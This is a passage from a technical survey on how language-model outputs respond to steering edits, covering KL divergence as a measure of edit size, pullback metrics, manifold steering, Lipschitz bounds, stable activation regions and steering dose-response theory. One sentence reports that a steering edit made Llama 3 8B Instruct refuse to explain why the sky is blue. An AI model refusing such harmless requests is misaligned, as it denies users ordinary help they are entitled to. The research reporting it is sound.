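| P before | Change in logit gap | P after | ½ΔᵀHΔ | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1 | 73.1% | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| 99% | +1 | 99.6% | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 99% | −1 | 97.3% | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 99% | −3 | 83.1% | 0.045 | 0.145 |

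Moving the logit gap by 1 gives a KL of about 0.12 nats when the model starts at even odds, but only about 0.005 nats when it is already 99% certain. Two edits with the same KL can therefore change the logit gap by very different amounts. For the large edit in the last row, the formula underestimates the KL by a factor of three.

KL also behaves like a squared distance. If the logit gap rises steadily with steering strength, KL at first rises with the square of the strength. Starting from even odds, changing the gap by 1 produces a KL of 0.12 nats, and changing it by 0.1 produces about a hundredth of that. The change in the gap per nat is therefore roughly 8 in the first case and 80 in the second, and it grows without limit as the edit shrinks. Dividing by √(2·KL) instead gives a usable slope, because √(2·KL) is proportional to the strength when edits are small.

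At high strengths the relation changes again. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) fitted straight lines to KL at multipliers of 5, 10 and 20. Softmax would produce a straight line once the edit has made a new token the most likely, because each further unit of strength then lowers the log probability of the original tokens by a constant amount. The slopes differed fivefold between cases and were steeper where the edit switched off more internal features, so the same multiplier disturbed some cases more than others. None of 30 steered outputs reached its intended target when KL was 12 nats or more. At 12 nats, the original tokens have become about 160,000 times less likely on average.

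The KL of a longer reply depends on how many tokens a researcher includes. Entesari and colleagues write it as a sum over the reply's tokens, with each term computed given the text the edited model has written so far. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 100 tokens, and changing an early word can change everything after it. Forced choices with one-letter answers avoid this complication, so they are a good place to start.

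### From the output back to an inner layer

Most edits act on an inner layer, well before the final vector. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change at that layer alters s. A shift δ in the residual stream moves s by approximately Jδ. Putting this in place of Δ gives

KL ≈ ½δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls G the pullback Fisher metric, because it carries the measure of size at the output back to the inner layer. The size it gives an edit does not depend on the units of the activations. If a model stored every activation at twice the scale, δ would double, G would shrink to a quarter of its value, and the KL would stay the same.

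Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for four layers of GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 entries. The largest eigenvalue was about 50 million to 95 million times the smallest. To produce the same small KL, a step in the least sensitive direction must therefore be 7,000 to 10,000 times as long as a step in the most sensitive one. Most of the sensitivity lay in the equivalent of 18 directions at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, an approximate calculation gave the equivalent of only three to six directions out of 4,096. A random vector lies almost entirely outside such a small set, which helps explain why it can be as long as a steering vector and have no effect.

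Researchers can also use the metric to design an edit. Let q be the direction in which a target score rises fastest. Among shifts that raise the score equally, the one along G⁻¹q, rather than q, has the lowest KL. To test this, Wang and colleagues steered models from one verb form to another, such as "run" to "runs". They raised the share of the new form to fixed levels between 30% and 90% and measured the KL over all unrelated tokens. In GPT-2 Small, five earlier steering methods disturbed those tokens by a median of 1.4 to 6.5 times as much as the shift along G⁻¹q.

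Some of that advantage came from other parts of the method. When Wang and colleagues replaced only G with ordinary length, the disturbance rose by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama and 2.5 in Qwen. The Llama and Qwen figures are for early and middle layers. In the deepest layers tested in those two models, the choice of metric made no significant difference. The tests also concerned verb endings, which are very different from preferences.

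The formula for G holds only for small steps, and useful edits are often large. In a simulated model, Wang and colleagues took steps typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the distance within which they could guarantee the formula's accuracy. The direction they computed from the formula was still almost identical to the true optimum. G is therefore better suited to comparing directions than to predicting the KL of a strong edit, which a researcher can measure by running the edited model.

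### Straight lines, manifolds and pullback paths

A response curve also depends on the path an edit takes as the dose grows. Ordinary steering follows a straight line, which can pass through activations that the model never produces on its own. Manifold steering follows a curve or surface fitted to the model's natural activations. Pullback steering chooses its path based on how the edit changes the output.

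In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the three in Llama 3.1 8B using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, which formed a loop in calendar order. They then moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, along the loop and along a straight line. Along the loop, the probability passed through the days in order, but along the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days. Near the line's midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any day.

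For pullback steering, Wurgaft and colleagues fixed a gradual path through the output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. The fitted curve matched those activations better than a straight line did. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the pullback path, against 42% for the straight line. The match was weaker for questions about people's ages, at 47% against 24%.

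Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, repeated the comparison on the same four tasks with the instruction-tuned version of the model. They computed the pullback metric exactly for weekdays and used a learned approximation, which needs less computation, for all four tasks. The two methods gave nearly the same paths on weekdays. The table shows how far the outputs strayed from natural ones along each kind of path. Lower numbers are better, and the scales of the two studies are not comparable.

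| Task | Wurgaft: straight | Wurgaft: manifold | Oozeer: straight | Oozeer: manifold | Oozeer: pullback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

The large advantage of manifold steering in the first study almost disappears in the second. But Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison was uneven. The pullback paths replaced the whole residual stream vector, while the other two changed only a 64-dimensional part of it and often failed to reach the target. For weekdays, the intended day was the model's top answer at the end of 29% of straight-line paths and 76% of pullback paths. A path that barely moves the model can score well because its outputs stay close to natural ones, which may explain the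 results for letters and ages.

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, tested about 2,000 personas, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict, in three open-weight models and found a similar pattern. Where the manifold route between two personas curved most, Llama-3.1-8B's personality scores moved towards the target in 69% of steps along the manifold, compared with 52% along the straight line. Where the route was nearly straight, the two methods did about equally well. Distance along the manifold was also a slightly better guide to choices. When similarity was judged by forced-choice answers alone, this distance identified the more similar of two personas 65% of the time, compared with 60% for straight-line distance and 50% for guessing. The personas came from prompts, so this last result concerns the unit of distance, not the effect of an edit.

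A sudden change in a model's choices along a straight line is partly due to the line, because the same model can move gradually between the same two endpoints along another route. The evidence for this comes mainly from answers with a natural order, such as days. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether more abstract behaviour, such as refusing a request, has a comparable geometry.

### The circularity objection

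When a model chooses between only two answers, A and B, any edit that gradually moves the probability of A from 10% to 90% must pass through 50%. Such edits differ only in how quickly the probability changes along the way. If a researcher measures the size of an edit by the change in that same probability, the probability necessarily changes at an even rate, and the response curve will look smooth for any model.

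Pinsker's inequality makes the objection precise. For any two distributions,

|P_after(A) − P_before(A)| ≤ √(KL/2).

An edit of 0.02 nats can therefore never change the probability of A by more than 10 percentage points, whatever happens inside the network. In the example that starts from even odds, the change is 23 points and the limit is 24.5. The same limit applies when KL is computed over the whole vocabulary. If a slight increase in steering strength suddenly reversed the choice, KL would jump at the same moment, and the plot would show a large edit with a large effect. The inequality doesn't limit the logit gap, which can change a great deal while KL stays near zero if the model is nearly certain. But the bound on probability changes holds for any model, so observing it provides no evidence about this one.

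Measuring the size of the edit on outputs other than those being tested avoids this problem. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses neutral prompts that don't overlap with the behaviour under test. For each steering direction, it searches for the strength that produces a KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 nats on those prompts, over 16 tokens, and only then measures the behaviour. Because the behaviour scores aren't used to set the strength, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits how much the behaviour can change. The same procedure can bring a random control direction to the same KL range.

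The resulting ratio, however, measures selectivity, or how much an edit changes the choice for a given disturbance elsewhere. A ROME edit that altered one fact and nothing else would have a size near zero and therefore a very high sensitivity. The ratio also depends on which prompts count as neutral. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, which sets its doses in a similar way, warns that equal KL on neutral sentences does not necessarily mean equal disruption of the task.

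Wang and colleagues measure off-target effects on the original prompt by leaving out the target tokens and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. This works when the target tokens have a small share of the probability, as they did in the verb experiments. In a forced choice, A and B usually have most of the probability, so the measure would reflect changes among tokens that the model almost never writes. Forced choices on unrelated subjects are a better measure for such experiments because they have the same format as the test but don't include the choice that the edit is meant to change.

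## Lipschitz constants, local slopes and sharp boundaries

How steeply a model's response changes can vary with the size and direction of the edit. Researchers summarise this variation with several quantities, and a model can be smooth by one of them and abrupt by another.

### Four measures of sensitivity

Let f(e) be the measured behaviour after an edit e, and let |e − e′| be the distance between two edits.

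- The global Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which |f(e) − f(e′)| ≤ L·|e − e′| holds for every pair of edits in the chosen range.
- The local Lipschitz constant at an edit e₀ is the value that L approaches as the range shrinks towards e₀.
- The directional slope is the rate at which f changes when the edit moves away from e₀ in one particular direction.
- The modulus of continuity, ω(δ), is the largest change in f between any two edits that are at most δ apart.

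Suppose a researcher steers with two perpendicular vectors of length 1, at strengths x and y, and the logit gap changes by 3x + 4y. The directional slope is 3 along the first vector and 4 along the second. Along the mixture (0.6, 0.8) it is 5, and along (0.8, −0.6) it is zero. The local constant is the steepest slope in any direction, which is 5. It is the same everywhere in this example, so the global constant is also 5 and ω(δ) is 5δ. A researcher who tried only the two original vectors would have put the model's sensitivity at 4 instead of 5.

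Linearity, monotonicity and differentiability are separate properties, as six response curves on doses d from −1 to 1 show.

| Response curve | Straight | Never falls | Differentiable | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2d | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| d² | no | no | yes | 2 |
| absolute value of d | no | no | not at 0 | 1 |
| cube root of d | no | yes | not at 0 | none |
| 1/(1 + exp(−1000d)) | no | yes | yes | 250 |
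| 0 below d = 0, then 1 | no | yes | not at 0 | none |

The absolute value has a kink but never changes quickly. The fifth curve has a slope at every point, so it has no kink, but that slope is very large near zero. Almost all of the curve's rise takes place between doses of −0.005 and 0.005.

The Lipschitz constant also depends on the range of edits considered. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) gives the exponential function as an example. It has a finite slope at every point but no finite constant over all numbers, because it keeps getting steeper. Between −1 and 1, its constant is about 2.7.

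### Whether a network can jump

A transformer computes its logits by multiplying matrices, adding vectors, rescaling them and applying a few fixed functions such as softmax. Each step is normally continuous, so the whole computation is too. For a fixed prompt, we can therefore keep the change in the logits as small as we like by making the edit small enough.

Layer normalisation rescales a vector by dividing it by √(variance + ε), where the variance is taken across the vector's entries and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied transformers that read strings of zeros and ones and output a single logit. They proved that if ε is above zero and the weights are bounded, the logit has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights that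 holds for all inputs of any length. If ε is zero, the division can amplify a change without limit when a vector's entries are nearly equal, and the proof fails.

A finite Lipschitz constant can still be enormous. In the analysis by Kövér and colleagues, the normalisation steps of a network with L layers can amplify a change in the input by a factor of up to (1 + 1/√ε)^L. With 32 layers and ε = 10⁻⁵, a common setting, this limit is about 10⁸⁰.

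In some real models, the output can jump discontinuously as the internals are edited. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores several MLPs for each token, and the model runs only the highest-scoring ones. An edit that reverses the order of two nearly equal scores can replace one MLP with another, and the output can change abruptly. Computers also round numbers, so any smooth curve becomes a series of tiny steps.

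For most models, then, asking whether the logits jump amounts to asking how steep they are at the resolution that matters. The modulus of continuity measures this as the largest change in output for a given dose step. For the fifth curve in the table, read as a probability, it is 98.7 percentage points for a step of 0.01, 24.5 points for 0.001 and 2.5 points for 0.0001. For the sixth curve, it is 100 points at every step size. A researcher who tests doses at intervals of 0.01 can hardly distinguish the two curves, and the difference has no practical importance if nobody will ever set the dose more finely than that.

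### How temperature turns a slope into a step

The slope of a choice probability, P(1 − P)/τ, follows from the two-option form of softmax, where g is the logit gap:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−g/τ)).

Differentiating with respect to g gives exp(−g/τ) / (τ(1 + exp(−g/τ))²). Since 1 − P equals exp(−g/τ)/(1 + exp(−g/τ)), this expression is P(1 − P)/τ. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to the dose is

dP/d(dose) = [P(1 − P)/τ] × dg/d(dose).

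The network determines the last factor, and whoever sets the temperature τ controls the first. Since P(1 − P) is at most 1/4, if the gap has Lipschitz constant L, the probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most L/(4τ).

As τ approaches zero, this limit grows without bound at the midpoint dose, where P is one half. At every other dose the slope shrinks towards zero, because P(1 − P) falls much faster than τ does. Moving P from 10% to 90% takes a change of about 4.4τ in the logit gap. If the gap rises by 2 per unit of dose, that transition covers 2.2 units of dose at temperature 1, 0.22 at 0.1 and 0.022 at 0.01, while the midpoint dose stays the same. At temperature zero, the curve is a step for any network whose logit gap crosses zero.

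A Lipschitz constant for the logit gap still guarantees that small enough edits won't change the model's choice at temperature zero. If the gap is 3 and no edit in the range can change it by more than 2 per unit, no edit smaller than 1.5 can reverse the choice. The guarantee depends on the ratio of the gap to the constant, so neither number means much alone. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) notes that dividing every logit by L turns any classifier with constant L into one with constant 1. The classifier's top answers stay the same, as does the size of the smallest edit that could change one of them.

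### Averaging over prompts and accumulating over tokens

Most experiments report an average over many prompts, which can hide abrupt changes in the answers to individual prompts. Suppose a model switches from answer B to answer A on each of 100 prompts when the dose reaches that prompt's threshold, and the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 1.00. The share of A answers then rises by one percentage point for every 0.01 of dose. On a plot, this looks like a straight line with a slope of 1, although no individual prompt responds gradually.

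The slope of the average measures how widely the thresholds are spread. If all 100 lay between 0.49 and 0.51, the average would jump as well. If they followed a bell curve, the average would be S-shaped, like many measured steering curves. The average can stay flat while every choice changes if half the prompts flip from A to B and the other half flip from B to A at the same dose.

An average cannot be steeper than its steepest component, so a sharp jump in the average means that some prompts jumped at least as sharply. But the average can be smooth whether individual prompts change gradually or abruptly. Researchers can see how individual prompts behave by plotting the logit gap for each one, or by recording the dose at which each one flips.

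Long answers have the opposite effect, because small changes add up. The overlap between two distributions is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It is 100% for identical distributions and zero for distributions with no output in common. Suppose that an edit moves 1% of the probability at each token, so that the next-token distributions of the original and edited models always overlap by 99%. It is then possible to pair the two models' random draws so that they write the same token 99% of the time at each step. Over 200 tokens they write exactly the same text with a probability of at least

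0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

The distributions over whole outputs are therefore only guaranteed to overlap by at least about 13%. The overlap does fall this low if, at each step, the edited model gives 1% probability to a token that the original never writes, because 87% of the edited model's 200-token outputs then contain that token at least once.

Other 1% shifts have far less effect. If both models choose between the same two words at each step, and the edit changes the odds from 50–50 to 51–49, the overlap after 200 tokens is still about 89%. The original model writes each text that the edited model can write nearly as often. A per-token measurement can't distinguish these two cases. Replies with different wording can also make the same decision, such as recommending the same portfolio.

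### Why proven bounds are so large

Proving that a model is insensitive to edits would require an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. For a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. For a chain of layers, the product of the individual constants is an upper bound.

This product is often far too high. For example, one layer might multiply the first coordinate of a vector by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next might do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they return every vector unchanged and have a constant of 1. Multiplying the constants assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Computing the exact constant would avoid this assumption, but Kim and colleagues note that this is NP-hard even for simple fully connected networks, so no efficient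 method is known.

Residual connections make the product of Lipschitz constants grow with depth. Each block adds its output to the stream, computing x + block(x), so if the block has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2. A model with 32 layers has 64 such additions, one for attention and one for the MLP in each layer, so the product can reach 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

Standard attention has a further problem. Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant at all if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their proof starts with tokens that are single numbers. Attention replaces each token xᵢ with a weighted average of all the tokens, where the weight on xⱼ is proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ) for some constant a. If xᵢ is zero, all weights are equal. A small change in xᵢ then shifts weight towards tokens on one side, and the average moves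 faster the more widely the tokens are spread. The slope at that point is

a × (variance of the tokens) + 1/N,

where N is the number of tokens. With a = 1 and the tokens 0, s and −s, the slope is 1 when s is 1, 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100. It has no upper limit because s has none.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs, and in most language models the normalisation before each attention layer keeps its inputs bounded. Real models can therefore have finite sensitivity despite the theorem, but any limit on that sensitivity has to take the size of the activations into account. A worst-case limit can also be much higher than the rates that occur on actual text.

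Newhouse and colleagues tried to build the guarantee into the model. They removed layer normalisation, changed how strongly attention responds to its inputs, and replaced x + block(x) with a weighted average of x and the block's output. After every training step, they also limited how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector. A small model trained to predict the next character in the text of Shakespeare's plays reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz constant below 2. They then trained models with 145 million weights to predict the next token of web text.

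| Model | Proven upper limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained, strictest limits | 10 | 21.2% |
| Constrained, looser limits | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Constrained, loosest limits | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 39.4% |

The last constrained model matched the baseline only after training on four times as much text. Its Lipschitz bound guarantees almost nothing, because it ensures that the output changes by less than 1 only when the input changes by less than 10⁻²⁶⁴. That is far smaller than the smallest positive number in the 16-bit formats that language models commonly use, which is about 10⁻⁴⁰.

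The true constant is probably far lower, because the calculation uses worst-case activation sizes. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in any activation of the constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Proven limits can be informative for small networks. Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate, one with a limit of 15.2 and the other about 7,619. Fooling the classifier with the lower limit took larger changes to the image.

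These limits describe changes to a model's input, but they also apply to edits to its internals. A steering vector added at layer 16 changes the input to the later layers, so the Lipschitz constant of those layers limits its effect. A weight edit changes the output of its own layer, and that change then passes through the rest of the network. For a large language model, no known limit of this kind is low enough to rule out any edit a developer might make.

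### Searching for the steepest direction

Without a useful upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, researchers have to rely on measurements. Any two edits give a rate, |f(e) − f(e′)| divided by |e − e′|, which by definition can't exceed the constant. The highest rate in an experiment is therefore a lower bound on the constant. More measurements can raise this bound, but they can't rule out a steeper place elsewhere, even if each measurement is exact. Sampling error adds a separate uncertainty.

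Random directions are especially unlikely to reveal the steepest slope. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/64 along any given direction. If the logit gap had a slope of 64 along one direction and zero along every perpendicular direction, random steering vectors would usually give slopes of about 1 or less.

The Jacobian makes a systematic search possible. As in the previous section, it is the matrix J of derivatives, now taken from one layer to a later one, so that a small shift δ at the first layer becomes approximately Jδ at the second. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as

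J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

The vectors vᵢ are perpendicular directions at the first layer, the uᵢ are perpendicular directions at the later one, and each singular value σᵢ is the factor by which the network stretches a small step along vᵢ. No small step of the same length changes the later layer more than one along v₁, so σ₁ is the local Lipschitz constant of the layers in between.

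Researchers can find v₁ by power iteration, without writing out the whole matrix. They start with a random vector v, compute JᵀJv, rescale the result to length 1 and repeat. Standard software for training networks can compute the products Jv and Jᵀu directly. Each round multiplies the component along vᵢ by σᵢ² before rescaling. If the two largest singular values are 3 and 1 and the starting components are equal, the component along v₁ is 59,049 times the component along v₂ after five rounds. To find v₂, researchers repeat the procedure, keeping the vectors perpendicular to v₁.

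An edit can have a large effect on a later layer without affecting a particular choice. For a single logit gap, the Jacobian has one row, the gradient, which is also the steepest direction. The singular vectors of the layer-to-layer Jacobian are more useful when a researcher doesn't yet know which behaviours might change. Their sign is arbitrary, so both v₁ and −v₁ need testing. They also depend on the prompt, and Azizi and colleagues showed that the most sensitive directions may be poor ones for steering.

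The directions at the other end of the list have almost no effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the Jacobian from activations to logits has a large null space, the set of directions it maps to zero. Adding any of these directions to a steering vector changes the vector but not its effect on behaviour. In experiments on five traits and two model families, adding perpendicular components to steering vectors produced behaviour indistinguishable from that produced by the originals. "Null" may be slightly too strong, because the smallest eigenvalue that Wang and colleagues computed for GPT-2 Small was tiny but not zero. Either way, a researcher can't infer that a vector is the model's own direction for a trait just because it steers that trait successfully.

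The Jacobian describes only how the output changes under small steps around one activation. If the model responds weakly near that activation and strongly a little further away, all the Jacobian's singular values can be small even though a moderate edit would change the output completely.

### Flat regions with sharp borders

There is good evidence that language models behave this way between some activations. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer. They moved the activation in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's, running the remaining layers at each of 50 evenly spaced positions. They measured the distance between the resulting final vector and the original one.

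When two prompts called for different continuations, the response stayed flat, rose sharply and then flattened again. One such pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve. When the two prompts had similar meanings, the response in the smallest model was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the residual stream contains stable regions, where the output barely changes, and that the output changes quickly at their borders.

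They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The median curve was steeper in larger models. In OLMo it was nearly straight before training and steepened during training, so the borders come from training and not from the architecture alone. When they started from the seventh layer of one Qwen2 model instead of the first, the curve was smoother but still rose sharply near the middle. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

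Along a typical line in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of MLP gates changed sign, but the output seemed to cross only one border. The sharp rise therefore comes from many small changes combined, not from the kink of a single unit switching on.

Later work confirms the flat regions in newer models and calls them activation plateaus. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) reports that the output changes little for most of the way and then shifts suddenly. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested six models, including Gemma-2-9B, on 30 short prompts. They rotated the residual stream vector at layer 2 towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and recorded the "plateau-breaking angle" at which the effect on the second-to-last layer passes a fixed threshold.

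The threshold was half of the largest effect seen along the less responsive of two directions. Even a perfectly linear response would reach it at some angle, so such an angle is not evidence of a sudden change. The angle is useful for comparing directions, whose sensitivity varied by a factor of up to about 70 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the effect as KL divergence.

They also tested whether models are especially sensitive to directions that represent a concept, such as gender or wealth, by mixing two such directions and measuring how far they had to push. If only total sensitivity mattered, the plateau-breaking angles for all mixtures would lie on an ellipse, which corresponds to an exponent p of 2 in their formula. A higher exponent means that a mixture is less effective than either concept alone. Concept directions gave p of about 2.3, and random directions gave about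 2. The effect appears in all six models but is slight. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula implies that the push grows by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), or about 5% at p = 2.3.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied these borders in Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 models. They moved activations around circles, which keeps their length constant, and measured how fast the output of a later layer changed per degree. Pairs of activations from real text usually had a barrier between them, a stretch where the output changed much faster than on either side, while pairs of artificial activations with similar statistics usually did not. Barrier height alone separated real pairs from artificial ones with scores between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

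If steering works by carrying an activation across such a barrier, the best strength should place it in the middle of the next region. Finlayson and colleagues tested this prediction by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at layer 16. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, the model's top prediction was Chinese 58.6% of the time with the plain steering vector and 74.8% with the best fixed strength. Choosing a separate strength for each token, so that the activation landed in the neighbouring region, raised this to 77.9%. The maximum possible with this vector was 82.4%.

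The prediction held, but the gain over a well-chosen fixed strength was 3 points, much less than the 16 points gained by tuning that strength. The comparison did not include other methods that adjust the strength for each token, so some of the gain could come from the adjustment itself and not from the regions. The same work includes a case closer to a decision, in which moving only the first token of Llama 3 8B Instruct's reply across a barrier made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

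Most of this evidence concerns distances between internal vectors or the next token in ordinary text, so it is only indirectly relevant to choices between options. It does show that a sharp change can arise in the network, before softmax or temperature is applied. Training can also change how steep the response is for only some inputs. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* that safety fine-tuning substantially lowers the local Lipschitz constant on unsafe inputs.

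### Flat regions in weight space

A network's output can also stay constant over long distances in weight space. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) define a flat ocean as a convex region around the trained weights where the outputs on a given dataset stay the same, within a small tolerance. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Flat oceans therefore differ from the rescaling of MLP matrices in the previous section, which also preserves the output but follows a curved path through weight space.

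Lanzillotta and Hofmann studied image classifiers, mostly small ones trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To find the flat directions, they replaced each unit's response curve with its tangent, the straight line that touches the curve at the unit's current input. They could then use linear algebra to find weight changes that don't change this simplified network's output for any image in the dataset. Finally, they measured how far they could move the real network's weights in those directions before its outputs changed by more than 0.001.

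In one network with 64 units per layer, the median distance was about 300 times that for ordinary random directions. The safe distance is the distance within which, with 95% confidence, at least 90% of the flat directions keep the outputs inside the tolerance. It was 0.316 for the fully connected networks and 1 for convolutional networks late in training, at least 100 times the corresponding values for random directions.

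Most of the flatness comes from units that are active on only some images. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so its incoming weights matter only for the images that activate it. If those images never vary in a certain direction, the weights can change along that direction without effect. The size of the flat space depended on the network's shape. In the second hidden layer, it made up 6.7% of the dimensions of weight space in a network 32 units wide and 87.9% in one 256 units wide. With the width fixed at 128, going from two to five hidden layers reduced it from 79.9% to zero.

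These figures do not carry over to language models, which are much wider and deeper and mostly use smooth response curves instead of ReLU. With GELU, one such curve, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found no exactly flat space in the tangent network, but they did find a large, approximately flat one. In two bigger image models, they could examine only the last layers.

Flatness in most directions does not guarantee that a model will resist a deliberate edit. A plain gradient step on a set of examples does not move the weights along directions that leave the outputs on those examples unchanged to first order, because the gradient of the loss has no component along them. But the gradient from fine-tuning on new examples may lie partly in these flat directions. The weights can then move a long way and change the answers to new inputs while the answers to the old ones stay almost the same.

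## How behaviour responds to the strength of a steering vector

A slope measured at a low steering strength is a poor guide to behaviour at higher strengths, so researchers also record behaviour over a range of strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory predicts that as strength increases, most individual tokens first become more likely and then less likely, while the probability of a whole concept follows an S-shaped curve. It also predicts that, at low strengths, general text prediction worsens with the square of the strength. A separate result is that at extreme strengths the output no longer depends on the prompt.

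### Why a token can rise and then fall

The proofs use a model much simpler than a transformer. Its vocabulary divides into separate groups of tokens, one per concept, and every prompt contains tokens from a single group. A token is more likely after a prompt from its own group than after any other prompt, and nothing else about the prompt affects its probability. The model stores one vector for each prompt and multiplies it by the output matrix, with no further layers and no normalisation. Its predictions match the probabilities in its training data exactly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts mix concepts, and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

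The steering vector is the usual difference of averages, here between prompts about the target concept and other prompts. Adding it with strength α raises the logit of each token z by αM(z), up to a constant that is the same for all tokens and cancels in the softmax. Here

M(z) = average of ln p(z) after the target prompts − average of ln p(z) after the other prompts.

M, which the theory calls the log-odds, is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. The steered probability of a token is then

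p_α(z) = p(z)exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)exp(αM(z′)),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose that there are only three tokens, with starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70 and log-odds of 2, 1 and 0.

| Strength | Token 1 (M = 2) | Token 2 (M = 1) | Token 3 (M = 0) | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 1.38 |
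| 3 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 1.75 |

The last column explains the middle one. Differentiating the formula gives

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M),

where the average weights each token by its current probability. Steering moves probability towards tokens with high M, so this average always rises. A token gains as long as its own M is above the average and loses once the average has passed it. For token 2 this happens at a strength of about 1.32, where its probability peaks at 0.40. Token 1 has the highest M and keeps rising, and token 3 has the lowest and keeps falling. Every token between the two extremes has exactly one peak, and tokens outside the target concept peak before those inside it.

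The logits in this example change linearly with strength. Token 1's logit rises by exactly 1 relative to token 2's per unit of strength, which takes the odds from 5 to 1 against token 1 to about 4 to 1 in its favour. A researcher who followed only the probability of token 2 might conclude that the vector stops working at a strength of about 1.3. In a forced choice, the same thing can happen to the probabilities of both labels at once if steering favours a third token, such as a word that names the concept.

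### The S-shaped curve for a whole concept

Let tokens 1 and 2 together make up the target concept. Their combined probability rises from 0.30 to 0.60, 0.87 and 0.97, even though token 2 is falling for most of the way. In general, the theory gives

P(concept) = ½[1 + tanh((r + ν(α))/2)].

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The whole expression equals the logistic curve that softmax produces for two options. The constant r is the concept's log odds before steering, and the function ν(α) is how much steering has raised them. The rate at which ν(α) grows is the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it.

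If that rate were constant, the curve would be exactly logistic. In the example, the log odds rise by 1.25 in the first step, 1.47 in the second and 1.71 in the third, because token 1 makes up a growing share of the concept's probability. The measured curve would therefore be somewhat lopsided. The theory guarantees that the target concept becomes more likely at every step, but not that the curve is symmetrical around its middle.

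Both r and ν depend on the prompt, so the curve's position on the dose axis does too. In the example, the concept reaches a probability of 50% at a strength of 0.69. On a prompt where its two tokens start out ten times less likely, with probabilities of 0.005 and 0.025, it reaches 50% only at a strength of 2.46. The vector and its effect on every logit are the same in both cases.

Concepts other than the target can behave in two further ways. If all of a concept's tokens have lower log-odds than the rest of the vocabulary, its probability keeps falling as the strength increases. If a concept contains neither the token with the highest log-odds nor the one with the lowest, its probability approaches zero at both strongly positive and strongly negative strengths.

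### The cost of steering and the limit at high strength

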